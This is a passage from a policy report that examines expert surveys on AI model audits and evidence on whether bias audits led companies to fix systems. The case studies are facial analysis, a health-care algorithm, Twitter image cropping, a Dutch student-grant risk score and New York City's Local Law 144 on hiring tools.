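| Commission third-party model audits before release | 84% | 1.80 |
| Commission external red teams before release | 82% | 1.76 |
| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 75% | 1.61 |
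| Publish the results of external scrutiny, with some exceptions | 50% | 1.42 |
| Commission third-party audits of their governance | 46% | 1.34 |
| Have an internal audit team that reports to the board | 51% | 1.29 |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 41% | 1.22 |
| Notify a government body before releasing powerful models | 25% | 0.90 |
| Let researchers from rival companies examine models before release | 18% | 0.72 |

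Respondents supported governance audits, which examine how a company makes decisions, much less enthusiastically than model audits. Schuett and colleagues suggest that fewer respondents may have known about them. The comparison is also imperfect because the statement on governance audits was optional and only 37 people answered it. But every respondent rated the statement on having an internal audit team, and it got no stronger support than governance audits. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should examine the whole company, but the near-unanimous support for model audits may not extend to the rest of their proposal.

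Respondents were also less enthusiastic about some steps that would give audits consequences. Half strongly agreed that companies should publish the results of outside scrutiny, and a quarter strongly agreed that companies should notify a government before release.

Company employees supported third-party model audits about as strongly as academics and people from civil society did (a mean score of 1.80, against 1.82 for each of the other two groups). They gave lower scores to pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities (1.36, against 1.91 for each of the other groups) and to notifying a government (0.55, against 1.45 for academics and 1.00 for civil society). None of these differences was statistically significant, and the groups were small. If the differences are real, employees may see an audit as less of a threat to their company's freedom to act than a pause or a duty to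 notify. Respondents couldn't explain their ratings, so the survey can't test this.

The wording probably raised agreement too. The statement about audits said only that companies "should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". It left the choice of auditor to the company and did not mention access, publication or what should happen after a bad result. Respondents could have strongly agreed whether they wanted a long investigation by a public body or two weeks of tests by a contractor. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that abstract statements probably raised agreement, but they consider this an advantage because agreement on general practices gives people a basis for working out the details. That is reasonable if the purpose is to start writing standards, but the 98% agreement is weak evidence that experts support any particular kind of audit.

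For *10 AI Governance Priorities*, Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues (2025) asked 44 civil-society organisations, including think tanks and research institutes, to rank ten measures, with ten points for first place, nine for second, and so on. Legally binding "red lines", which would prohibit certain high-risk or uncontrollable systems, came first with an average of 7.25 points. Mandatory third-party audits of general-purpose AI came second with 6.52, ahead of plans for handling AI emergencies (5.98) and protection for whistleblowers (5.27). Regular international summits came last with 3.16.

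This is better evidence that audits are a priority for these organisations, because they had to place audits above something else. But the item also called for rigorous checks on whether companies keep their safety commitments, with follow-up and penalties for those that don't, and the organisations may have valued the penalties more than the audits. An item about supporting the international network of AI safety institutes, whose work includes shared auditing standards, came only sixth, with 4.36 points.

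The ranking is also limited to ten measures. The organisers of an event during the Paris AI summit in February 2025 collected proposals from 61 participants and condensed them first to 15 and then to ten. All ten were already popular with this community, so the measure ranked last doesn't necessarily have little support.

### What would reduce risk if done well

In a 2024 survey, 76 experts assessed whether 27 measures would reduce several kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% agreed that third-party audits before deployment would reduce it. The range was 70% to 86% for risk assessments before deployment, and 70% to 91% for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information. These answers are closer evidence of expected effect than general support for audits, since someone may think companies should commission audits because they are cheap or good for public trust, without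 expecting them to reduce harm much.

Audits were among the highest-rated measures, though incident reporting scored somewhat higher. The ranges overlap, so they don't show that incident reporting was ahead for every risk. If experts do prefer it, that may be because incident reports describe failures that have already happened, whereas auditors working before release have to predict them. The two measures may work better together, because auditors can use reports of real failures to decide what to test next.

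These percentages show how many experts favor a measure, not how large its effect would be. If 87% of experts think audits would reduce a risk, they might expect a reduction of 2% or of 50%. A measure that 65% of experts support could therefore prevent more harm than one that 90% support.

The answers also assume competent enforcement. This is a sensible way to find out whether a measure could work in principle, but it takes for granted that auditors have enough access, companies fix the problems auditors find, and regulators punish companies that don't. Those are most of the steps between a test and less harm, and governments need to know whether they happen. Later sections examine the evidence on whether companies respond to findings and whether regulators enforce audit laws.

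At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible, so the ratings hardly differ between measures. Technical feasibility is also a low bar. Auditing every frontier model before release is technically feasible, for example, but it would also require money, qualified auditors and the companies' cooperation.

A larger and more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), doesn't settle how much audits would help. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of earlier answers before answering again. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They put the chance above 10% for 18 of the risks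 if organisations and governments carried on as they were, but for only five in a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations". Those five included dangerous capabilities and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks.

These experts evidently expected mitigation to help, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask them to rate individual measures, so testing could account for most of the expected improvement or very little of it. The experts placed most of the responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, but considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable. One argument for outside audits is that they could give some protection to people who can't examine the systems themselves, but the experts did not rate this.

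### What is likely to happen

The US panel that placed mandatory audits near the bottom was asked a more political question. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study by the research organisation RAND, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts about ways to give AI developers incentives to prevent catastrophe. The experts considered 11 categories of law and policy over three rounds in January and February 2025.

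The experts favored voluntary safety standards and incentives for finding and disclosing risks. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising categories. They were not optimistic about most of the others either, and by the end of the study they had become more doubtful that most categories were feasible. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues conclude that policymakers may do better to focus on promising measures that don't need federal involvement.

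Political pessimism may not be the only reason the panel ranked mandatory audits low, since its members also doubted whether most of the categories were desirable. The ranking is still compatible with a good opinion of testing, because someone has to test a system to find a risk worth disclosing. The panel seems to have been more sceptical of compulsion than of examination by outsiders. Romanosky and colleagues also mention legal safe harbours, which would protect researchers who look for faults from certain legal consequences. Fear of legal action is a barrier to some outside audits, so this protection could lead to more testing without making it mandatory.

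Under a voluntary approach, however, companies with good safety practices have the least to lose from disclosure, and those that most need an audit can decline it. An audit requirement with a small chance of becoming law may still be worth pursuing if no other measure would reach the companies that decline.

Opinions about feasibility also go out of date faster than opinions about whether a measure would work. The RAND panel answered well before Anthropic's chief executive proposed making embedded evaluators part of AI legislation. His proposal could change an expert's estimate, though one company's support doesn't make such a law likely.

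*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, academics and others in two rounds in mid-2024. Respondents tended to see the policies they found most desirable, such as giving citizens a greater role in governing AI, as less probable and less feasible. They also broadly agreed that whether European AI rules keep up with the technology will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on the rules' technical details or scope.

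If Ojanen and colleagues' respondents are right, this implies that whether a law mentions audits matters less than whether the authorities will have the staff and determination to act on them. It also suggests that surveys that assume good enforcement leave out a factor that experts consider decisive.

### How testing won a vote that audits never reached

The oldest of these surveys, described in *Delphi Study Report* (Santiago, Stahl and colleagues, 2020), asked about desirability and likelihood together. Its details show how much a ranking can depend on the method. The survey ran in three rounds from late 2019 to October 2020 for SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI and big data.

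In the first round, respondents named problems and proposed solutions in their own words, giving 41 usable responses. Regulation was the most common proposal, while only two people proposed third-party testing and external audits. The researchers used these answers and other work from the project to list 52 measures. In the second round, respondents rated the measures from 1 to 5 for how desirable, feasible and probable they were. This round had 26 usable responses, and about 20 people rated each measure. The researchers averaged the three scores and sent the 15 measures with the highest averages to the final round.

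| Measure | Desirable | Feasible | Probable | Average | In the final round? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigative journalism about AI | 4.70 | 4.37 | 4.37 | 4.48 | Yes |
| Methods for systematic and comprehensive testing | 4.55 | 3.70 | 3.45 | 3.90 | Yes |
| Open letters to governments and the public | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 | 3.89 | Yes |
| Third-party testing and external audits | 4.21 | 3.84 | 3.32 | 3.79 | No |
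| Certification | 3.90 | 3.74 | 3.47 | 3.70 | No |
| A new agency to regulate the safety of algorithms | 3.48 | 3.14 | 2.59 | 3.07 | No |

Third-party audits ranked 17th, two places short of the final round. They ranked 14th for feasibility and 16th for desirability but joint 20th for probability, so doubts about whether audits would happen lowered their overall rank the most. Open letters reached the final round because they are easy to write, even though respondents considered them less desirable than audits. The 19 people who rated audits gave them 216 points in total, and six more points would have put audits in the final round.

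In the final round, 43 people each chose up to three measures for immediate action. Testing methods came first with 16 votes, although they had ranked 13th of 15 on the earlier scores. Frameworks, guidelines and toolkits for managing projects got 13 votes, and dialogue with, and scrutiny by, the people affected by AI got 10. Two other measures got nine votes each, so third place was decided by a single vote. The lead for testing is more convincing because the average measure got about eight votes, but 27 of the 43 respondents did not choose it.

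Third-party audits were not an option in the final round, so the result doesn't show that experts preferred testing to auditing. It also doesn't show that they wanted compulsory testing, because the item was about testing methods, and a respondent could want better methods without wanting a law that requires companies to use them. One argument respondents gave for the measure was that established methods would make ethical compliance cheaper and therefore easier to require later.

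Santiago and colleagues report that many of the reasons respondents gave in the final round, across all the measures, concerned public awareness, transparency and clearer requirements. None mentioned preventing or remedying harm. The suggested signs of success for testing included wide adoption by companies and mentions in their annual reports, both of which could happen even if companies ignored the test results.

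No regulatory measure reached the final round, although regulation had been the most popular idea in the first. Santiago and colleagues were not surprised that the softest options ranked highest, because these were relatively cheap, quick and politically easy. The SHERPA project, which commissioned the ranking, still recommended stronger EU regulation and an EU agency for AI, based on its other research.

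### Why the rankings differ

The table compares the surveys that asked about policies or measures. "Desirable", "effective if done well" and "feasible" are different judgements, and no survey clearly measures all three.

| Survey | When and who | What respondents judged | Main result for testing and auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago and colleagues | 2019–20; 26 to 43 experts per round, mostly European | Desirable, feasible and probable, averaged; then priority for immediate action | Testing methods first of 15; third-party audits 17th of 52 |
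| Schuett and colleagues | 2023; 51 experts, about half from AGI companies | Desirable | 98% support for capability tests, model audits and red teaming |
| 2024 survey of 76 experts | 2024; specialists in several kinds of risk | Effective if done well | 62–87% agree that audits before release reduce risk |
| Ojanen and colleagues | 2024; 29 experts on European policy | Desirable and probable | No headline result on audits; enforcement matters more than technical detail |
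| Romanosky and colleagues | Early 2025; 24 US experts | Desirable and feasible in the US | Mandatory audits among the least promising of 11 categories |
| Jeanmaire and colleagues | February 2025; 44 civil-society organisations | Desirable, as an urgent priority | Mandatory audits with penalties second of ten |

The 2023 survey and the RAND study also cover different kinds of audit. Companies would arrange the audits in the survey voluntarily, whereas the law would require those in the RAND study. An expert could support voluntary audits but oppose mandatory ones, or could dismiss voluntary audits as public relations and want only mandatory ones.

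The same beliefs can produce opposite rankings, depending on the question. Suppose an expert thinks that well-enforced mandatory audits would cut a risk by 30% but have only a one-in-five chance of being adopted and enforced properly. The expert also thinks that a scheme to reward the disclosure of risks would cut the risk by 10% and has a four-in-five chance of happening. If researchers tell the expert to assume competent enforcement, audits rank first, with a 30% reduction against 10%. If they ask which policy is more promising, the disclosure scheme ranks first, because its expected reduction is 8% and that of audits is 6%.

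The calculation assumes that a poorly enforced audit law has no effect, but audit washing could make it harmful. If a measure is very good when done well and harmful when done badly, its rating in a survey that assumes good enforcement will be too high for a government that isn't sure it can enforce the measure well.

### How much the surveys can tell us

None of these panels is a random sample of experts, which would be hard to draw because nobody has a complete list of people who understand AI governance. Schuett and colleagues say their selection probably favoured people they already knew. SHERPA recruited from its own advisory board, its mailing list and its partners' contacts. The civil-society survey went out through the sector's own networks. People who spend their careers on AI governance may know more about audits than anyone else, but they may also be more inclined to think audits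 work. Some of them work for organisations that would carry out the audits.

Low response rates add to the problem. SHERPA invited 231 people and never got more than 43 usable responses in a round. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 and heard from 29. People who replied may have had more time or stronger opinions than those who didn't. SHERPA's shortlist came from 26 people's ratings, but its final round drew 43 responses, so unless some people answered that round twice, at least 17 of the final voters hadn't helped produce the shortlist.

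The share of industry respondents varied greatly between surveys. Only two people from industry answered Ojanen and colleagues' first round and one answered the second, and the civil-society survey was not aimed at companies. In the 2023 survey, about half the respondents worked for companies that the recommendations would apply to. Company employees know how long an audit would take and what it would interrupt, so panels without them may underestimate the practical difficulties. But employees also have a reason to prefer audits that their employers control. Reporting results separately for each group, as Schuett and colleagues did, would help if the groups were large enough for the differences to be meaningful.

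Another gap is experience with past audits. Schuett and colleagues suggest that future surveys include safety engineers and experts from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They could say which inspections found serious faults and which became a formality. Their experience might not transfer to AI, where the technology changes much faster, but it is based on decades of results.

Near-universal agreement is also hard to interpret because respondents can agree with 50 good ideas without choosing among them, while a company with a limited safety budget has to choose. Ranking forces respondents to choose, but it can make a weak preference look firm. Some of Ojanen and colleagues' respondents found the ranking questions hard and considered many of the options equally important, so the researchers dropped rankings from the second round.

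Agreement between experts is also less informative when they rely on the same evidence. If 50 engineers each inspect a different bridge and report that the same type of bolt fails, their reports are 50 pieces of evidence. But the agreement of 50 experts who have all read the same few papers arguing for AI audits may add little to those papers. Delphi studies can correct misunderstandings by showing participants each other's reasoning, but further rounds don't produce new measurements.

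Experts could still be right that audits reduce harm, and their judgement is useful while better evidence is scarce. They can reason from how companies behave, how tests work and what has happened elsewhere. The surveys are good evidence that testing and outside audits of models have wide support among people who work on AI governance, including many at AI companies. They also help show where opposition is likely. Almost no respondents oppose the suggestion that a company should test its models, but more oppose legal requirements and duties to inform governments.

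Researchers could learn more about harm from a survey that described a particular audit. It might be a yearly examination by an auditor the company doesn't choose, with access to a version of the model without safeguards, and with a regulator able to delay release. Researchers could ask how much this audit would reduce a specific harm within three years, both with good enforcement and with the enforcement the respondent actually expects. Comparing it with other measures that cost the same would give a more useful ranking. If a government later introduced such an audit, researchers could check which experts had been right.

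## Have bias audits led companies to fix their systems?

Some companies have fixed biased systems after an audit. The best evidence comes from facial-analysis software, because researchers retested the audited companies' products and compared them with products the first audit had left out.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a face as male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so the researchers built their own from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type.

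In April and May 2017, the three products were correct roughly 88% to 94% of the time overall. They misclassified 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Poor photographs did not fully explain the gap. Among the South African members, whose photographs were of similar quality, Microsoft's only errors were on darker-skinned women.

The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017 with no company named, and published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the percentage of faces that each product got wrong.

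| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| IBM (named) | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4 | Not tested | 0.0 | Not tested | 8.7 |
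| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5 | Not tested | 0.0 | Not tested | 6.6 |

All three named companies' systems improved most for the group they had served worst, and they did not become less accurate for lighter-skinned men. IBM's software still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women.

When IBM ran its own version of the audit, it reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini had measured 17%. IBM counted only the answers to which its software assigned a confidence score above 99%. A customer who relied on IBM's test would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

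### Did the audit cause the improvement?

If researchers had retested only the three named companies, the whole industry might simply have been getting better, for instance because more varied training data had become available. Amazon and Kairos make that explanation less likely. Their error rates for darker-skinned women in 2018 were about as bad as those of the named companies before the audit. IBM and Microsoft also referred to the audit when they announced their new versions. Kairos knew about the audit too, and its chief executive responded to it publicly, so knowing about the problem was evidently not enough to fix it within a few months. (Kairos was also much smaller than IBM or Microsoft.)

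The comparison has gaps. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. If Amazon's error rate had started at 50%, it would have improved slightly more than IBM's did. The sample was only five companies, and the researchers didn't choose at random which to name. IBM released its new version so quickly that some of the work may have begun before the audit. The companies might also have tuned their software to the test. The researchers hadn't released their photographs, but their paper contained enough information for a company to collect the same ones.

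A later test with different photographs makes tuning a less likely explanation. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Microsoft, Amazon and a third company, Clarifai, on pictures of 80 celebrities in October 2019. By then the follow-up audit had named Amazon, and Amazon had released a new version. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 points for Amazon and 19.1 points for Clarifai, which no public audit had covered.

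Amazon therefore went from one of the worst results to almost no gap after researchers named it. The two tests used different photographs, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the celebrity pictures were hard enough to reveal a large gap in Clarifai's system. Together, the three studies are fairly strong evidence that public audits led companies to fix this fault.

### Repairs that went no further than the audit

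The celebrity test also covered tasks that nobody had publicly audited at these companies. When the software guessed people's ages, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon, and darker-skinned women again had the worst results. Age is harder to guess than gender, and each group had only 20 celebrities, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Still, Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks that auditors test.

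A false match by facial software is usually a more serious error than a wrong gender label, because it could lead the police to the wrong person. After the first audit, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

In these audits, the researchers had enough access to detect the fault and report it, and repeat tests confirmed the repair. Nobody measured whether fewer people were harmed as a result. More accurate gender labels may not be an improvement for everyone, since software that sorts people into two genders can exclude or endanger transgender and non-binary people even when it works as intended.

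The repairs also had drawbacks. To make its training data more diverse, IBM collected Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to appear in a facial-recognition dataset.

In June 2020, IBM left the facial-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law. These decisions may have prevented more harm than the repairs did. Campaigners had cited the audits when asking companies to stop selling to the police. But the companies acted during nationwide protests against racism, so it's hard to say how much the audits contributed.

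### A health-care algorithm that mistook cost for need

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses, and use software to find those who need it most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The researchers could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores and what it was designed to predict, access that outside auditors seldom have.

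Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for consideration. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, without using race, and the health system spent about $1,800 less per patient per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of illnesses. The algorithm's cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so an auditor who checked only their accuracy would have passed the algorithm.

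The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to include the improvement in a future version of the product.

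It is unclear whether the correction reached patients. The manufacturer, Optum, said it appreciated the research but called the conclusion "misleading", according to a news report kept by the AI Incident Database. Optum argued that cost was only one of the things that should influence the choice of patients, and that doctors' judgement mattered most. But Obermeyer and colleagues had found that doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

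New York's health and financial regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, the day the paper was published. They told it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its model was very good at predicting cost. This was true, but the bias came from the model's success at predicting cost.

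In this case, the repair has been shown to work only on historical data. To show that it reduced harm, a health system would have to use the new version and report who then got help. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* points out that even a fair score might not lead to fair enrolment, because enrolment also depends on whether staff can reach patients, whether patients trust them and what language the patients speak.

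The study may have prompted a competitor to check its own products. Milliman (2020), which sells similar software, tested two of its models using the study's definition of bias and reported no sign of a problem, though it had an obvious interest in that result.

A more recent paper, *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms*, compares two versions of a different health algorithm, which identifies medically frail adults in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The redesigned version found more of the frail white, Black and Hispanic people but did little to narrow the gaps between them. It found 53% of frail white people, up from 39%, and 42% of frail Black people, up from 26%, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 12.8 to 11.5 percentage points. It also found about 14 points more of the frail Hispanic people, but the gap between them and white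 people hardly changed (10.2 points before and 10.4 after). An auditor would need to measure both the share found and the gaps to see this mixed result. The comparison shows that a redesign can help, but it doesn't show whether audits lead to redesigns.

### Removing a system and repaying people

Twitter responded to bias in its photo-cropping software by largely removing the feature. The software predicted which part of a photograph people would look at first and cropped previews around it. Twitter had tested it for bias before launch and found none. In September 2020, users posted pictures in which it seemed to prefer white faces to Black ones. Twitter's researchers tested it again and reported in 2021 that it moderately favoured women over men and white people over Black people. In May 2021, Twitter's phone apps began to show photographs of standard proportions in full.

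A few months later, Twitter published the cropping software and offered prizes to people who found other harms in it. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, showed that it also favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. If Twitter had only retrained the software to treat Black and white faces equally, these other biases might have remained. Wherever the company stopped cropping, it removed all such biases, including any that nobody had found. This is one of the few cases in which the fix itself is good evidence that a particular harm ended, although a badly cropped preview is fairly mild.

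The harm was more serious in the Netherlands, where the government agency DUO pays larger grants to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk score to help decide whom to investigate for falsely claiming the larger grant. The score depended on a student's age, type of education and distance from the parental home. In 2023, journalists reported that students from migrant families were heavily over-represented among those accused of fraud, and DUO stopped using the score. The accounting firm PwC and the non-profit Algorithm Audit then investigated and found that DUO had been more likely to check students with a migration background, even though the score did not use ethnicity.

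The Dutch government apologised in 2024 and later that year set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. This went further than the other cases because people affected by the system got money back. Repayment reduced the harm, but some of it came a decade late. DUO is also a public body that answers to a minister and a parliament. A company that sells biased software may never know who lost out because of it, and those people may not know either.

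### How much does public naming matter?

Raji and Buolamwini think it helped that the first facial-analysis audit named several competitors at once, because a company that did nothing would have looked worse as soon as a rival improved. The results fit this explanation, but the companies also got private notice, heavy press coverage and a clear measure of success. They could also apparently fix much of the problem with more varied training data.

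The health-care case shows that a company may cooperate before anyone names it. The manufacturer had already confirmed the fault and helped test a correction when the researchers published their paper, which did not name the company. The manufacturer may have expected journalists to identify it, as they soon did, but it may also have wanted a better product or thought the correction would be cheap.

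Publicly naming a company should work best when its customers care about the fault and can buy from someone else. Dutch students could get their grants only from DUO, so the pressure on it had to come through politics. Companies that few people have heard of may have little to fear from bad publicity.

An experiment could isolate the effect of publicly naming companies. Researchers could audit 40 similar products, send every company its results, publicly name a random half of the companies three months later, and then retest all 40 products. The difference between the two groups would show how much naming adds to private notice, although the unnamed companies might also improve for fear of being named next.

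### The audits nobody hears about

These cases probably make audits look more effective than they are. A follow-up that finds no change is less interesting and harder to publish than one that finds a large improvement, and many auditors never check whether the company fixed the fault. Suppose 100 audits find a fault and 20 of the companies fix it. If researchers publish follow-ups on ten of the successes and eight of the 80 failures, readers will see a success rate of 56% instead of 20%.

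These numbers are invented, but most of the auditors surveyed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues had seen recommendations ignored. Researchers also tend to neglect repairs. Kun observes that discussions of accountability usually leave out the step of changing the AI system.

Some successes also go unreported. Verma and colleagues note that companies rarely share internal audit results with outsiders. A company that finds a bias and quietly removes it before launch may prevent more harm than one that responds to a scandal, but outsiders can't count such fixes. The published cases therefore show that companies can fix biased systems after an audit, sometimes within months, but not how often they do.

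Auditors could reduce the problem by announcing each audit and the date of a repeat test before they know the result, then publishing both results whatever they find. Governments could go further by making audits compulsory. If companies complied and someone checked that they had, the record would no longer depend on which companies volunteered or which results researchers found interesting.

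## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias every year and to publish the results. The city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, becoming the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. In the early months, researchers found few published audits. They couldn't tell how many of the employers without one were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

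### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify job applicants and candidates for promotion. It applies only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined this phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Software is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

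The law applies if an employer bases its decisions 40% on a tool's score, 30% on experience and 30% on a written test. If the employer instead gives the three factors equal weight and never lets the score overrule the others, the law doesn't apply, although the tool is the same and applicants may notice no difference.

The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't require ratios for age or disability, so a compliant audit could miss a tool's bias against people over fifty. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But DCWP does not approve auditors, and a vendor may arrange the audit of its own product, according to the agency's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

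The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, including each group's number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio. It must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use such a tool. A general notice on its careers page is enough, and the law doesn't require the employer to offer another way of applying.

The law, as published on intro.nyc, sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a year of violations could cost an employer roughly half a million dollars.

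The law sets no passing score. In one of DCWP's own examples, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". 75% of Hispanic men score above the median, but only 25% of Asian women do, an impact ratio of 0.33. Under Local Law 144, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but someone would have to bring a case under them.

The law therefore depends on publicity. Applicants are supposed to avoid employers with biased tools, and employers are supposed to choose fairer tools to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits.

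### What 155 students could find

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). Eleven employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

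The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, who tend to go into professional jobs, so it was not typical of the city's employers. When compiling the list to sample from, the researchers also included employers they already knew had published audits, which probably raised the count. But the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent by email.

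The search also tested whether the law could help applicants. In searches that found no report, students had typically clicked through about 19 pages. Employers put the reports in website footers, drop-down menus and lists of other legal notices, and most of the documents that students thought might be audit reports were something else. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Even an applicant who understood a report couldn't use it to compare the tool with human decision-makers, because employers don't have to publish impact ratios for decisions made by people.

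### Why nobody can calculate the compliance rate

The roughly 95% of employers without a report did not necessarily break the law, because many of them may not have used a covered tool. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used such a tool, but 9% if 200 did.

An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The employer may not use hiring software, may use it in a way that falls outside the law's definition, or may have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Even the 18 reports are an imperfect count of employers that had to publish, since one employer posted its audit with a long disclaimer saying the law didn't cover its tool.

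Asking employers helped little. For the study, Consumer Reports, which tests products for consumers, emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers had no power to check whether these employers were right.

As with many laws, employers decide for themselves whether this one applies to them. Outsiders can't check that decision because it depends on how much weight recruiters give to a score. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They also want employers to file their reports in one public place. The law's narrower definition may have one benefit, since it gives employers a reason to rely less on the software.

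### What the published audits show

Almost all the published results look good. The reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

There are reasons to doubt that the tools in general were this fair. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, people in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several audit providers also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. The auditors' impressions are weaker evidence than a measurement of the market would be, but they fit employers' incentives. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for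 discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost much more than the city's fines.

If federal authorities pursue fewer cases based on unequal selection rates, employers will have less to fear from publishing a bad audit result, but also less reason to fix the tool.

The rules also allow auditors to omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Auditors omitted about a fifth of all ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The exemption is meant to avoid misleading results from small samples, but a percentage is a poor way to do that. In an audit of 10,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 190 people, which is enough to detect a large gap. In DCWP's "culture fit" example, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of the applicants, so the auditor has to calculate a ratio for them even though one person's score could change it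 greatly.

Employers can also share an audit. The 18 employers in the study had posted only 13 different reports, because some had used their vendor's report. The rules allow an audit to combine data from several employers, but an employer can rely on it only if it has contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Combining data gives the auditor a larger sample, but it can hide a disparity at one company. Suppose one employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6. At the other employers, the same tool selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The combined ratio is 0.96, and every employer can publish that figure, including the one whose own ratio is 0.6.

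For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men, an employer that interviews only those 20 will interview no women.

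### Who does the audits

Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, a company that carries out audits under the law. Another audit company, Eticas, collected and analysed published audits and built software to automate the required calculations. Its *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) criticises the metrics, the reliability of the data and the choice of groups the audits cover. Audit companies have an interest in pointing out the law's gaps, because they would earn more if it required broader audits. But their objections to the calculations are easy to check, as the example above shows.

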